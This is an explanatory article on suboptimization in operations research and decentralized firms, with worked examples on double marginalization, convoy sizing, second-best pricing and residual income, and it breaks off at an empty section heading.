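# Suboptimization in operations research and decentralized organizations

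## What suboptimization means and why it happens

Suboptimization means optimizing one part of a system by that part's own standard of success. The term comes from operations research, which uses scientific method to choose among ways to reach a goal. Writers on management, economics and systems engineering have since adopted it. Every department of an organization can improve by its own measure while the organization as a whole does worse than it could have, and sometimes worse than before.

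Here, a unit is any part of a system that makes its own decisions, such as a department, a division, a firm in a supply chain or a software agent. The centre is the head office, planner or coordinator responsible for the whole. Units exist because no centre can decide everything. McKean (1953) pointed out in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* that the top management of a large corporation cannot compare every schedule, machine and employee at once, so it leaves narrower choices to divisions, which leave still narrower ones to foremen. A person does much the same when he divides his income among food, clothing and housing, and then buys shoes without reconsidering the whole budget.

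To rank its options a unit needs some rule or test, which is its criterion. McKean stressed that a criterion is nearly always a stand-in. A machinery maker wants profit, but it cannot trace how each way of delivering spare parts would change its profit, so its delivery department might look for the cheapest way to reach every customer within 48 hours. (McKean was elaborating on Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, for whom the usefulness of a study depended particularly on a shrewd choice of criterion.)

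Suppose the delivery department runs its own trucks. Other departments may then have to send their goods by rail in part-loads, at a higher cost. The trucks can also carry advertising, which benefits the firm but not the delivery department. Both are external effects, meaning costs or gains that one unit's decision causes for another and that its own criterion leaves out. McKean compared them with the smoke from a factory that burns soft coal, which raises the neighbours' laundry bills but does not affect the factory's accounts. Teaching material from the Open University gives a simpler example of a purchasing manager so keen on cheap components that quality and production suffer.

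The trucks also show how a unit can misjudge the cost of what it uses. If the firm already owns them, the relevant cost is their opportunity cost, not the price it paid. Opportunity cost is the value the trucks would have in their best alternative use. That is the resale price if the firm could only sell them, and more if another department could put them to good use. McKean thought that private firms seldom make large errors of this kind, because most things they use have market prices, and that governments run a greater risk, especially when they estimate the cost of military operations.

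### Senses of the word

McKean used "sub-optimization" neutrally, to mean choosing "among a relatively narrow list of operations or resource allocations" at any administrative level below the highest. In this sense, every department suboptimizes every day, well or badly. The entry *Suboptimization* in Principia Cybernetica Web, an online encyclopedia of systems theory, gives the example of a city that optimizes its streetcars when its larger aim is a better public transport system. According to the entry, analysts cannot avoid suboptimizing because they always neglect some things and hold others fixed.

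The critical sense of the term adds a negative judgment. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Suboptimization*, which cites a 1965 text by Machol, contains two claims. The weaker is that optimizing each subsystem independently will not in general produce the best result for the system. The stronger is that improving one subsystem may make the whole system worse.

Operations research textbooks also use the term in a sense that concerns methods of calculation and has no necessary link with organizations. Gass and Harris (2001), in *Suboptimization*, define it as finding a solution by a procedure that does not guarantee an optimum, usually using rules of thumb. A dispatcher who always sends a van to the nearest customer next suboptimizes in this sense, even if he plans the whole route alone and in the interest of the whole firm. Hitch and McKean wrote in the neutral sense, but later usage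 leans towards the critical one.

### When separate optimization is harmless

In one class of problems the units can ignore each other at no cost. Let unit i choose an action xᵢ from its own set of options, and let the value of the whole be

V(x₁, …, xₙ) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ).

Each term depends on only one unit's action, and no unit's choice limits another's options. If every unit picks the action xᵢ* that maximizes its own term, then vᵢ(xᵢ) ≤ vᵢ(xᵢ*) for any other action xᵢ. Adding these inequalities over all the units gives V(x) ≤ V(x*) for every combination of actions, so the separate choices are also the best plan for the whole.

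In *Decomposition Methods*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Boyd calls such a problem separable. The measure of the whole does not have to be a sum, as long as it never gets worse when one part's result improves. For example, if two teams with separate staff work on a project at the same time, the project takes as long as the slower team, and it ends soonest if each team finishes as soon as it can.

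The argument assumes that each unit's criterion ranks its options in the same order as vᵢ. A foreman whose criterion is the number of rejects per month can lower that number by running his line very slowly, which harms the factory even if it is perfectly separable.

### What breaks the separation

When there are external effects, one unit's term depends on another unit's action, so v₁ depends on x₂ as well as x₁. In *The problem of suboptimization*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen gives the example of a car buyer who can pay extra for a catalytic converter. One car's exhaust spreads so thinly that the owner will never notice its effect on his own health, so he doesn't buy the converter. If every buyer does the same, they all breathe polluted air, even though cleaner air would have been well worth the price of the converters.

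Units can also depend on each other through shared resources, so to plan separately they need separate options as well as results that add up. Heylighen derives the problem of suboptimization from the old maxim that the whole is more than the sum of its parts, and reasons that a system whose result was a plain sum would avoid it. But two departments whose results add up still cannot plan separately if both draw on one budget of 100, because whatever one spends is unavailable to the other. On a common pasture, herders share a limited supply of grass and also affect each other's results, since a herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from it while his neighbours bear most of the loss of grazing.

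Danskin's *On Suboptimization* (1966) describes a natural way to divide a shared budget when the total is a sum over the parts. Each part does its best with its share under every possible split, and the split with the highest total is chosen. Danskin reports that this procedure is also called "suboptimization". It works whenever the task is only to maximize the total, but it can fail when one side allocates its resources first and an opponent then responds. In his example with three systems, the full solution gave 0.465 of the first side's resources to system one, nothing to system two and 0.535 to system three. When he solved for the first two systems separately, keeping each side's combined share for the pair at its value in the full solution, 0.031 moved from system one to system two. The smaller problem does not account for the opponent's ability to respond by shifting resources among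 all three systems.

Some changes help only if several units make them together. Heylighen's wolves can kill a moose as a pack, though no single wolf could. In a hypothetical industrial example, a parts plant and an assembly plant both use an old design, and the firm earns 10. It would earn 15 if both switched to a new design, but only 4 if one switched, because the parts would not fit. Neither plant can therefore raise the firm's profit by acting alone. The car buyer goes wrong because his criterion leaves out the harm to other people's lungs, but the two plant managers can stay stuck at 10 even if they care only about the firm's total profit.

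### Two divisions and a double markup

A small numerical example makes the loss from an external effect easy to measure. A supplying division makes a component at a cost of 4 per unit. A selling division turns each component into one finished product at no further cost and can sell q products at a price of 20 − q each.

If the firm decides as a whole, its profit from selling q products is (20 − q)q − 4q, or 16q − q². Profit rises until 16 − 2q = 0, so the firm sells 8 products at a price of 12 and earns 64.

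If each division pursues its own profit and the supplier is free to set a price w for the component, the selling division earns (20 − q − w)q, which is largest when it buys q = (20 − w)/2. The supplier anticipates this and expects to earn (w − 4)(20 − w)/2, which is largest at w = 12, halfway between 4 and 20. The selling division then buys 4 components and charges its customers 16. The supplier earns 32 (8 per unit) and the selling division earns 16 (4 per unit), for a total of 48. This is a quarter less than the firm could have made, and customers also pay more.

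| Component price | Quantity sold | Price to customers | Supplier's profit | Seller's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| 10 | 5 | 15 | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| 12 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 48 |

Neither division has miscalculated. With components at 12, selling a fifth product would cut the selling division's profit from 16 to 15, so it stops at four, although the extra sale would earn the supplier another 8. The supplier keeps its price at 12 because a cut to 10 would reduce its profit by 2, although it would raise the selling division's by 9. The example also supports the stronger of the two claims in the critical sense of "suboptimization", because raising the component price from 4 to 12 increases the supplier's profit by 32 and lowers the firm's by 16.

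This loss of output and total profit, which occurs when a supplier and its buyer each add a margin above cost, is called double markup, or double marginalization. Economists usually credit the idea to Spengler's *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* (1950). Gabrielsen, Johansen and Shaffer (2018) recount that American courts at the time were beginning to regard vertical integration, the union of a supplier with its customer, as illegal in itself. Spengler objected that the courts were treating it like a merger between competitors. Merging a supplier with its customer can remove one of the two margins and so lower the final price.

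Spengler gets too much credit for the idea of double marginalization. Linnemer (2022), in *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization*, finds that Spengler's article contains no formal proof, only an informal discussion with a numerical example, and traces the idea back more than a century. Cournot described it in 1838, using two monopolists who sell the copper and the zinc that go into brass. Charles Ellet, an American engineer, described it for transport lines in 1839 and calculated that dividing one line between two companies raises the toll by a third. Both saw that a merger would benefit the sellers and their customers. In Cournot's version, the two sellers set their prices at the same time. Edgeworth introduced the version in which the supplier sets its price first, as in the example above, in 1897.

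The size of the loss depends on the order in which the divisions set their margins. Linnemer's formulas for a straight-line demand curve, applied to the two divisions here, give a final price of about 14.67 if both set their margins at the same time and 16 if the supplier sets its margin first. The loss also grows with the number of divisions in the chain. If a third division added its own margin in sequence, the price to customers would reach 18, sales would fall to 2 and total profit would fall to 28.

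### Dominated outcomes and lower totals

A joint result is dominated if a feasible alternative gives every unit at least as much and some unit more. The outcome of 32 and 16 is dominated if the two divisions can agree on a quantity and share the proceeds. They could sell 8 products, earn 64, and give 40 to the supplier and 24 to the selling division, leaving each 8 better off. Both would also gain from any other split of the 64 that gives the supplier more than 32 and the selling division more than 16. These figures do not determine which split to use, and Linnemer notes that the older literature on a single seller facing a single buyer also left open how the two would share the joint profit.

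Whether an outcome is suboptimal depends heavily on which alternatives are "feasible". Suppose the divisions cannot make side payments and can only trade at a set price per component, with the selling division free to buy as many as it likes. The supplier earns the most at a price of 12, which gives a total of 48. A price of 10 would raise the total to 55 but leave the supplier with 30, and a price of 4 would restore the full 64 but leave the supplier with nothing. The total could be higher than 48, but no feasible alternative dominates the price of 12, because every other price hurts the supplier.

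Some outcomes are dominated even when the parties cannot pay each other. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, which Heylighen also counts as suboptimization, each prisoner does best for himself by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Both therefore betray and receive severe sentences, although they would have received mild ones if both had stayed silent.

A centre that owns both divisions loses 16 when their combined profit is 48 instead of 64, whether or not the outcome is dominated. It can prevent this loss by ordering the supplier to charge 4. This is the simplest use of a transfer price, the price one division of a firm pays another. Two independent firms have no common owner to give that order, so a supplier that must give up 32 for its customer to earn 64 will agree only if it receives some of the gain.

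## Choosing criteria for part of a problem, 1940 to 1968

In the example of the two divisions, profit measures the success of each part and of the whole. The analysts who developed operations research during the Second World War rarely had such a common measure, so they had to choose a criterion for each problem. One problem was how many merchant ships should cross the Atlantic in each convoy. Wartime figures show that the best answer depends heavily on the criterion.

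### Convoy size and sinkings

The US Navy analysis *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* divides a submarine's task into finding ships, getting into position to fire, and hitting them. Grouping ships makes them much harder to find. A hundred ships sailing alone give a submarine a hundred chances of a sighting, while two convoys of 50 give it two. However, a convoy is visible from further away than a single ship, mainly because at least one ship in it is usually making smoke. The analysts assumed that detection range grows as the cube root of the number of ships, n. Because a convoy of n ships is one target instead of n, the number of contacts falls by a factor of n^(2/3), which is 16 for 64 ships.

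Once a submarine is in position, the size of a large convoy hardly affects the damage it does. In the analysts' example, a torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards, fired from 2,000 yards to the side, can pass through about three columns of ships but can't reach the columns beyond. The analysts put its chance of hitting a ship at 44 per cent and expected a salvo of four torpedoes to sink between one and one and a half ships.

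The records fit this account. The analysts studied 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. On average, U-boats sank about one ship per convoy, whether the convoy had 10 to 29 ships or 50 to 69. The number of escorts was also nearly the same. Each ship in the largest convoys therefore ran about a third of the risk of a ship in the smallest. The analysts cautioned that there were too few losses to put the statistics on convoy size beyond question.

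Large convoys also bring escorts together. In another calculation, ten merchant ships and one escort become ready to sail each day, and aircraft can spend 12 hours a day protecting convoys. The planner can send small convoys often or large convoys less often.

| Ships per convoy | Escorts per convoy | Days between sailings | Average wait for a sailing (days) | Relative risk per ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
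| 30 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0.26 |
| 90 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.09 |

If the criterion is the number of ships lost, convoys should be as large as possible. The analysts concluded that, for safety alone, convoys should be larger than those the Allies normally sailed.

### Cargo delivered

Merchant ships crossed the Atlantic to deliver cargo, so time spent waiting in port reduced how much they delivered. Large convoys made the wait longer because they sailed less often and crowded the harbour when they arrived. The analysts imagined a ship that spends 10 days at sea and 15 in port when convoys have 30 ships, but 20 in port when they have 90. Its round trip takes 30 days instead of 25, so it makes a sixth fewer voyages. (The analysts put the loss of cargo at 20 per cent, but that is the increase in the length of the trip.) While the delay lasts, it reduces deliveries as much as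 sinking one ship in six would.

They made a similar comparison between convoys and ships sailing alone. In a sample of American coastal shipping from June 1943, convoyed ships spent 43 per cent of their time in port, nearly half of it waiting for convoys to form. At sea they had to keep to the convoy's speed. As a result, they carried only 69 per cent of the cargo they could have carried sailing independently.

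The analysts assumed that, for each month at sea, 4 per cent of ships in convoy and 20 per cent of independent ships would be lost. A fleet of independent ships would start with a large lead in deliveries, then lose it as U-boats sank more of the fleet. After about three months the convoyed fleet would carry more cargo per month, but it would take six or seven months to catch up in total cargo delivered.

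Someone who counts only sinkings would always choose convoys, but someone who counts cargo must also estimate how long the war will last, which is a question outside the convoy problem. The analysts leaned towards convoys when in doubt, because wrongly leaving ships unprotected in a long war seemed to do more harm than wrongly convoying them in a short one.

### Why every study is partial

Wartime analysts could see fairly soon whether their advice worked. Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, contrasts them with the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US Air Force after the war. RAND was recommending weapons that the Air Force might have to keep using for 10 to 15 years, and no battles were being fought that could test its advice. By January 1951 its staff were writing about the "criterion problem", the difficulty of finding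 a valid test for ranking one system above another.

Hitch, who headed RAND's economics division, took the problem to the wider profession in 1953. He complained that analysts usually adopted the first plausible measure of success they thought of, or tried several and compromised among the results. He warned that this could make their calculations worse than useless, since a precise answer to the wrong question may mislead a client more than no answer. He also thought that no one outside economic theory had tried to explore how lower-level and higher-level criteria are related, and *Combat Problems, Weapon Systems, and the Theory of Allocation* took up this remark later that year.

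In his lecture on Hitch's paper, McKean separated two easily confused difficulties, one of which he called incomplete optimization. No study can optimize fully, because a firm would have to compare every possible use of its resources, allow for every event outside its control, and judge the results by what it ultimately wants. The machinery maker that compares trucks with railways may overlook air freight. It may also choose correctly for its present factory and then find that management is moving the factory, or that sales on the West Coast have suddenly grown.

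Even a firm's ultimate aim of maximizing profit can be ambiguous. One policy may bring higher profits next year and another higher profits in five years, while a third brings more in every year but carries a risk of ruin. Managers cannot rank these policies until they decide how much they value early profits and how much risk they will accept. McKean concluded that some incomplete optimizations may do worse than flipping a coin.

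McKean used "suboptimization" neutrally, for the kind of incomplete optimization that comes with delegation. This delegation does not require a second person. A man who buys shoes within his clothing budget has, as McKean put it, delegated the choice to himself "in another capacity". He needs a simpler test for choosing shoes than his lifetime welfare, and that test can be wrong. The criterion problem can therefore arise without any conflict of interest, just because a person lacks the time to reconsider everything at once.

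### Ratios and fixed targets

McKean told a story about a motorcycle policeman chasing a speeding driver who had secretly tuned up his car. The policeman judged his own speed by comparing it with the car's, so when the car shot ahead, he thought his motorcycle had stopped and got off to see what was wrong.

Organizations make similar but less painful mistakes. A sales department may aim for the highest sales per dollar of selling expense, and a government office for the most letters per typist. McKean objected that an organization generally wants the largest gain minus cost, and the option with the highest ratio of gain to cost may not provide it.

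Suppose a firm keeps 50 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for production. A small campaign costs $10,000 and brings in $100,000 of sales. A large one costs $40,000 and brings in $280,000. The small campaign yields ten dollars of sales per dollar spent and the large one only seven, so a department judged by this ratio picks the small one. But the small campaign adds $40,000 to profit ($50,000 less $10,000), while the large one adds $100,000 ($140,000 less $40,000). The ratio doesn't reflect scale. It ranks options correctly if they all cost the same, because dividing their gains by the same number leaves the order unchanged. Return on investment, which many firms use to judge their divisions, is also a ratio and has the same weakness.

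RAND's own early work relied on ratios. Watts describes its large bombing study of 1950, directed by Edwin Paxson, which ranked combinations of atomic bombs and bombers by the damage they would do per dollar, per pound of aircraft lost or per aircrew lost, depending on the calculation. The Air Force rejected the study's recommendations on both bombs and bombers, and Watts infers that the ratios left out things the Air Force cared about.

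Analysts can avoid ratios by fixing a target and looking for the cheapest way to meet it. McKean thought this was often good enough if the target was sensible. An oil company might look for the cheapest way to store a petroleum product while keeping gum below a certain level after two months. The cheapest method could still leave the product with too much sediment or ash, or ruin its colour. Similarly, customers who want parts within 48 hours also want them undamaged.

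Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, advised analysts to beware of criteria that need one constraint after another to keep them from giving absurd results. He was commenting on a talk in which Koopman had discussed screens, the formations of escorts that protect shipping from submarines. One suggested criterion was the probability of preventing submarines from getting through the screen. Hitch pointed out that a navy could probably do best by this test if it kept all its ships in harbour. If the analyst rules that out, the best answer appears to be very dense screens. Dense screens use many escorts, so the navy can form only a few, and perhaps too little shipping will cross the Atlantic. The analyst could then add a constraint to prevent that too.

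Judging convoys by the number of ships sunk has the same fault, since U-boats at sea cannot sink a ship that never sails. Some constraints are legitimate, such as a navy's limited number of escorts. A constraint is suspect when it stands in for something valuable that the criterion leaves out, which here is delivered cargo. Hitch's remedy was to go back to the purpose of escorts, which is to increase the flow of shipping.

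He also rejected two ways in which analysts avoided choosing a criterion. They could let the client choose, though the client might understand the consequences even less than they did, or they could run the computer on every measure they could think of and take a kind of majority vote, as if all the measures were equally good. In a passage from *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* that Watts quotes, Hitch and McKean (1960) wrote that there is "no all-purpose criterion", because the right test depends on the available options, on what the decision-maker must take as given and on what is measurable.

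### McKean's checks

McKean gave analysts three questions to ask when they work on part of a problem, rather than a general rule. The questions are what the resources would be worth in other departments, how the operation affects the costs and gains of other operations, and whether the criterion is consistent with the aims of the whole organization. His standard for the last question was the criterion top executives would use if they had to examine the problem themselves.

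A convoy planner could apply all three checks. Escorts assigned to his convoys cannot hunt submarines elsewhere. A convoy of 90 ships may delay other vessels that need the same berths. A criterion of fewest sinkings conflicts with the aim of supplying the war. He can make these checks without a plan for the whole war, but each requires some information from outside his office. Delegation exists partly to spare him from collecting that information.

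Prices can supply some of that information. McKean described how the US Department of Defense had begun to run certain services like private businesses. The Navy, for example, sold clothing, printing and sea transport to military units instead of giving them away. A unit that has to pay for printing has a reason to consider what else the money could buy. Marshall (1953) proved for a simple case the theorem behind Hitch's "Golden Rule" for allocating scarce resources in *A Mathematical Note on Sub-Optimization*, which appeared in the same journal issue as Hitch's paper. For a more general treatment, he referred readers to Arrow's work on welfare economics, which sets out conditions under which prices can guide separate decision-makers to an efficient result.

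McKean judged such charges by whether they would lead people at lower levels to adopt criteria that agree with those at the top. He thought soldiers who buy their clothing from an allowance would take care of it much as the Department of Defense would want. If they also had to buy their rifles and hand grenades from the allowance, he thought their choices might serve the department badly.

The two cases differ in who bears the consequences. A soldier who looks after his boots saves money and still has good boots, but one who saves money on grenades endangers his comrades and the outcome of the battle as well as himself. The price of a grenade reflects what it costs to supply, not its value to the rest of his unit. McKean was reasoning about likely behaviour and reported no trial of either arrangement. He also left open how to set the prices. Jack Hirshleifer, one of the colleagues he thanked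 for help with the lecture, later answered that question for divisions of a firm.

### Whether problems can be cut to size

The philosophers C. West Churchman and Russell Ackoff, who helped make operations research an academic subject in the United States, were more sceptical about dividing problems. They argued that analysts should study a system as a whole, because the value of a part depends on how it interacts with the others. Ackoff later liked to illustrate this with a car. If engineers took the best engine, gearbox and brakes from all the models on the market, they could not build the best car from them, because the parts would not fit together.

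Hitch agreed that parts interact but denied that this made partial studies worthless. He wrote that an analyst "must cut his problems down to workable size" but can still reach valid conclusions if the criterion is consistent with higher aims. The analyst can recognize the general features of the larger problem without solving it in full detail.

The convoy study gives Hitch a good deal of support. Its analysts found the flaw in counting sinkings without modelling the whole war, and they identified the most important higher-level fact, the war's likely length. McKean's account of incomplete optimization also weakens the advice to study the whole system, since every study leaves something out and the advice does not tell an analyst where to stop. Ackoff's car example is harder to answer. A criterion for engines alone cannot show whether an engine fits the chosen gearbox, so someone has to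 consider the two together.

### The theorem of the second best

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster raised another difficulty in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). An economy or a firm reaches its best result when certain conditions hold everywhere, such as price being equal to the cost of supplying one more unit. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if something prevents one of these conditions from holding, satisfying the others is in general no longer best, even where that is still possible.

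A made-up case shows how this can affect a unit that follows a good rule. Army units can send loads by sea or by air, and each load costs 2 to carry either way. The value to the units of *a* loads by sea and *b* loads by air is

14a + 14b − a² − b² − ab.

The last term makes sea and air transport substitutes, because each load that goes by air reduces the value of sending another by sea. The units order loads until one more would be worth no more than its price. The table shows what they order at different prices and the total value of the loads minus the cost of carrying them.

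| Price by sea | Price by air | Loads by sea | Loads by air | Value less cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 48 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 45 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 45.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 45 |

If both services charge what a load costs, the army does as well as it can. Now suppose the sea service charges 5 and the air service cannot change that. An air price of 2 then draws too much traffic from the sea, where one more load would be worth 5 to the units and cost only 2 to carry. Each extra load by air displaces half a load by sea, so the army loses half of that difference of 3, or 1.5. The air service should therefore add 1.5 to its cost of 2 and charge 3.5.

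This is a problem for anyone who gives units a rule that would be right only if the rest of the organization were well run. An air service that follows the rule perfectly can leave the army worse off than if it had departed from the rule slightly. McKean told analysts to check the value of resources in other departments, but even that value may be misleading if those departments use the resources badly.

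But the air service can find its best price without a plan for the whole army if it knows how much the sea service overcharges and how much of the sea service's traffic moves to the air. If the two services were not substitutes, the last term would disappear from the formula and a price of 2 by air would again be best, whatever the sea service charged. A unit has to correct for mistakes elsewhere only to the extent that its own decisions affect the losses from those mistakes.

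### Opponents who respond

Danskin found a case in which correct information about the rest of a problem is not enough to solve one part of it. By contrast, if one side divides its resources among several systems and only wants the largest total, an analyst who knows the correct share for a group of systems can solve for that group alone.

Danskin showed that this method can still work when an opponent is also dividing a stock of resources. Suppose neither side can gain by changing its plan while the other side's plan stays the same. Then neither can gain by rearranging its resources within one group, because the results in the other groups would not change. The analyst can therefore treat each group as a smaller contest, using the share of resources that each side devotes to it.

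It can fail in a max-min problem, where the first side looks for the plan that gives the best result after the opponent has seen the plan and made the most damaging response. The table adds the opponent's allocations to Danskin's example with three systems.

| | System one | System two | System three |
|---|---|---|---|
| First side, full problem | 0.465 | 0 | 0.535 |
| Opponent, full problem | 0.615 | 0 | 0.385 |
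| First side, systems one and two only | 0.434 | 0.031 | – |
| Opponent, systems one and two only | 0.575 | 0.040 | – |

An analyst given only systems one and two, and the correct totals of 0.465 and 0.615, finds it better to put a little into system two. But he assumes the opponent must spend exactly 0.615 on the pair, and in the full problem the opponent can also use system three.

The air service could correct its price with two more facts, but this analyst goes wrong even with the right totals. He would also need to know how the opponent would change those totals in response to each plan, which he can work out only by considering all three systems together. Danskin's single example, calculated to slide-rule accuracy, is enough to refute the general rule but doesn't show how often the rule fails.

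Convoy planners also faced an opponent who could respond. Once ships sailed in convoy, U-boats made fewer contacts, so they began to hunt in packs. The first boat to find a convoy followed it and reported its position by radio so that others could join the attack. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* estimated that sailing in convoys of 30 would cut a ship's risk to about a tenth. In American waters in early 1942, monthly losses were 4 per cent in convoy and 20 per cent outside it, so convoys had cut the risk only to about a fifth. The paper suggested that each U-boat that found a convoy had, on average, brought in one more.

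## Return targets and budgets for divisions, from the 1920s

Return on investment is a division's yearly profit divided by the capital it uses. By the time McKean criticized ratios, large American companies had been judging their divisions by return on investment for about thirty years. Du Pont, the maker of explosives and chemicals, developed the measure, and General Motors adopted it in the 1920s.

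### Du Pont and General Motors

*Relevance Lost* (Johnson and Kaplan, 1987), a history of management accounting, traces the practice to the company that three du Pont cousins built from many separate explosives firms after 1902. Some of its activities needed far more plant than others, so profit as a share of sales was a poor basis for comparing them. Two products may each earn ten cents on a dollar of sales, but one that needs a dollar of plant is a better use of money than one that needs four dollars. The cousins therefore looked at what each activity earned on the capital invested in it.

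Donaldson Brown, who worked on the company's finances, split the ratio into two parts:

profit / capital = (profit / sales) × (sales / capital).

A division with capital of 100 that earns 25 on sales of 250 has a profit margin of 10 per cent and annual sales of 2.5 times its capital. Multiplying the two gives a return on capital of 25 per cent. If the return falls, head office can see whether costs have risen or too much capital is tied up in stocks and machinery.

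Du Pont reorganized into product divisions in 1921. That year Brown moved to General Motors, in which Du Pont had bought a large stake. General Motors had nearly run out of money in 1920, when its car divisions kept ordering materials while demand collapsed. Alfred Sloan, who became its president in 1923, let each division run its own operations and judged it largely by its return.

Brown saw the danger in this. In a 1924 article on pricing at General Motors, he wrote that management should not necessarily seek the highest possible rate of return, but should expand as long as each increase in volume earned at least the cost of the extra capital. A division manager whose superiors praise him for a high rate of return has a reason to stop expanding sooner.

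### Refusing a profitable project

Suppose capital costs the company 10 per cent a year, and a division earning 25 a year on capital of 100 can invest another 20 in a project that earns 3.6 a year. The project returns 18 per cent, well above the cost of capital, but it would lower the division's return from 25 to 23.8 per cent (28.6 on 120). If the centre judges the manager by return on investment, he will refuse the project.

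By contrast, if a weak division earns 5 on 100, a project earning 1.4 on 20 raises its average return, even though the project returns only 7 per cent on money that costs 10 per cent. Managers judged by this ratio therefore tend to invest too little in divisions with high returns and too much in those with low returns.

Residual income removes both errors. It is the division's profit minus a charge for the capital it uses:

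residual income = profit − (cost of capital × capital).

| | Capital | Profit | Return on investment | Residual income at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong division | 100 | 25 | 25% | 15 |
| With the 18% project | 120 | 28.6 | 23.8% | 16.6 |
| Weak division | 100 | 5 | 5% | −5 |
| With the 7% project | 120 | 6.4 | 5.3% | −5.6 |

A project raises the ratio if it earns more than the division's present average, but raises residual income if it earns more than the cost of capital. The owners would apply the second test. The strong division could also raise its ratio by selling assets of 20 that earn 4, since it would then earn 21 on 80, or 26.25 per cent, but its residual income would fall to 13.

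According to Biddle, Bowen and Wallace in *Evidence on EVA®*, economists have recognized the idea of residual income since the 1770s, and General Electric gave it that name in the 1950s. From the late 1980s, the consulting firm Stern Stewart sold a version called economic value added (EVA) to more than 300 clients. The firm listed over 160 possible adjustments to the accounts, but most clients used only a few.

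Biddle and colleagues describe a manufacturer on the American west coast that changed its purchasing after adopting EVA. Its purchasing group had bought directly from manufacturers at low prices, but these suppliers demanded large minimum orders and rigid delivery dates, so parts piled up. The group's criterion included the price of parts but not the money tied up in storing them. Senior managers moved much of the buying to wholesalers, and the firm was reportedly willing to pay up to 15 per cent more for parts to keep its stocks low.

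A capital charge adds only the cost of capital to a division's accounts. The supplying division that sold components at 12 instead of 4 would do the same under residual income, because its accounts would still omit the sales that the buying division loses.

### Managers who expect to move on

A project's residual income, discounted at the cost of capital and added up over its life, equals its net present value, which is the discounted value of its receipts minus its cost. A manager who will stay for the whole project and discounts the future as the owners do can therefore choose projects by residual income without harming the owners' interests, but one who expects a promotion next year cares mostly about next year's figure.

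Suppose a machine costs 300 and brings in 125 a year for three years. At 10 per cent its net present value is about 10.9, so the company should buy it. Most companies would use straight-line depreciation, which spreads the cost evenly at 100 a year. The capital charge is highest in the first year, when the machine's book value is still 300.

| Year | Receipts | Depreciation, straight-line | Capital charge | Residual income | Depreciation, annuity | Capital charge | Residual income |
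|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 100 | 30 | −5 | 90.6 | 30.0 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 125 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 99.7 | 20.9 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 125 | 100 | 10 | 15 | 109.7 | 11.0 | 4.4 |

Under straight-line depreciation, a manager who will leave after a year sees only a loss of 5 and turns the machine down. The annuity method starts with less depreciation and raises it as the capital charge falls, so their sum is the same each year. Both methods give the same discounted total, but under the annuity method the machine looks worthwhile every year.

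This works because the receipts are level. If they grow, the centre has to let the charges grow with them. Rogerson (1997), in *Intertemporal Cost Allocation and Managerial Investment Incentives*, proved that only one way of spreading the cost always leads the manager to invest the efficient amount, and that the resulting measure is residual income. Let I be the cost of an investment, cₜ its receipts in year t and P the discounted value of all its receipts. The centre charges the division I × cₜ/P in year t, covering depreciation and capital together. The division keeps

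cₜ − I × cₜ/P = cₜ × (P − I)/P.

P − I is the net present value, so a project adds to residual income in every year with receipts if this value is positive and reduces it in those years if negative. The manager's horizon no longer affects whether he accepts a project. For example, a machine that costs 300 and brings in 60, 120 and 240 has a first-year residual income of −70 under straight-line depreciation, but about 6 under Rogerson's rule. The centre needs to know only the pattern of receipts over time, not how profitable the project is, because doubling all the receipts also doubles P and leaves the charges unchanged.

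Reichelstein (1997), in *Investment Decisions and Managerial Performance Evaluation*, reached a similar result for managers who accept or reject projects. Among measures that combine accounting figures linearly, only residual income leads managers to accept every project with a positive net present value and no others. Many depreciation rules achieve this if managers discount the future at the owners' rate, but owners who do not know the managers' rate need one particular rule.

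The right pattern of charges also depends on whether the firm invests once or repeatedly. In the 1997 model, the firm invests only at the start, so the charges follow demand for what the asset produces. Rogerson (2008), in *Intertemporal Cost Allocation and Investment Decisions*, considered a firm that can buy more assets every year. Owning an asset saves this firm from buying a new one, so the charge should follow the cost of replacing the part of the asset that survives. If a machine works equally well until it wears out and prices are constant, the yearly charge is level even if demand is growing.

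These rules assume that managers have no other conflict with the owners. Dutta (2007), in *Dynamic Performance Measurement*, explains that a manager who knows more than head office about a project can usually use that knowledge to get extra pay. The company may then do best to charge divisions more than its true cost of capital and give up some projects that would otherwise be worthwhile. A refusal like that of the division earning 25 per cent may then result from deliberate policy.

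### What firms did after adopting residual income

Wallace's *Adopting residual income-based compensation plans* (1997) compares 40 firms that began to base pay on residual income with 40 similar firms that kept traditional plans. Biddle and colleagues summarize how the adopters changed relative to the other firms.

| Measure | Relative change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Sales per dollar of assets | +14% |
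| Sales of assets | +100% |
| New investment | −21% |
| Share repurchases per share | +112% |
| Dividends per share | +1% (not statistically significant) |

Residual income rose by nearly $190 million a year relative to the control firms. Managers evidently responded to the capital charge, but it is less clear that shareholders gained. A 21 per cent cut in investment helps shareholders if managers dropped only projects that earned less than their cost of capital, but can hurt them if managers also dropped worthwhile projects that were slow to pay off, and the figures do not separate the two. The plans also may not explain all of these changes, since the firms chose to adopt them, perhaps because their managers already expected good years, and some firms reorganized at the same time.

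The effect of a capital charge on investment should depend on what the firm used before. A manager paid on profit alone treats capital as free and would accept a project that earns 1 on capital of 20, so the charge should make him invest less. A successful manager paid on return on investment has been refusing good projects, so the charge should make him invest more. *How Does Residual Income Affect Investment?* (Balachandran 2006) found that investment followed opposite patterns at firms switching from the two kinds of plan. The changes within each group were weaker and mixed, so the study only partly supports the theory.

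### Budgets as targets

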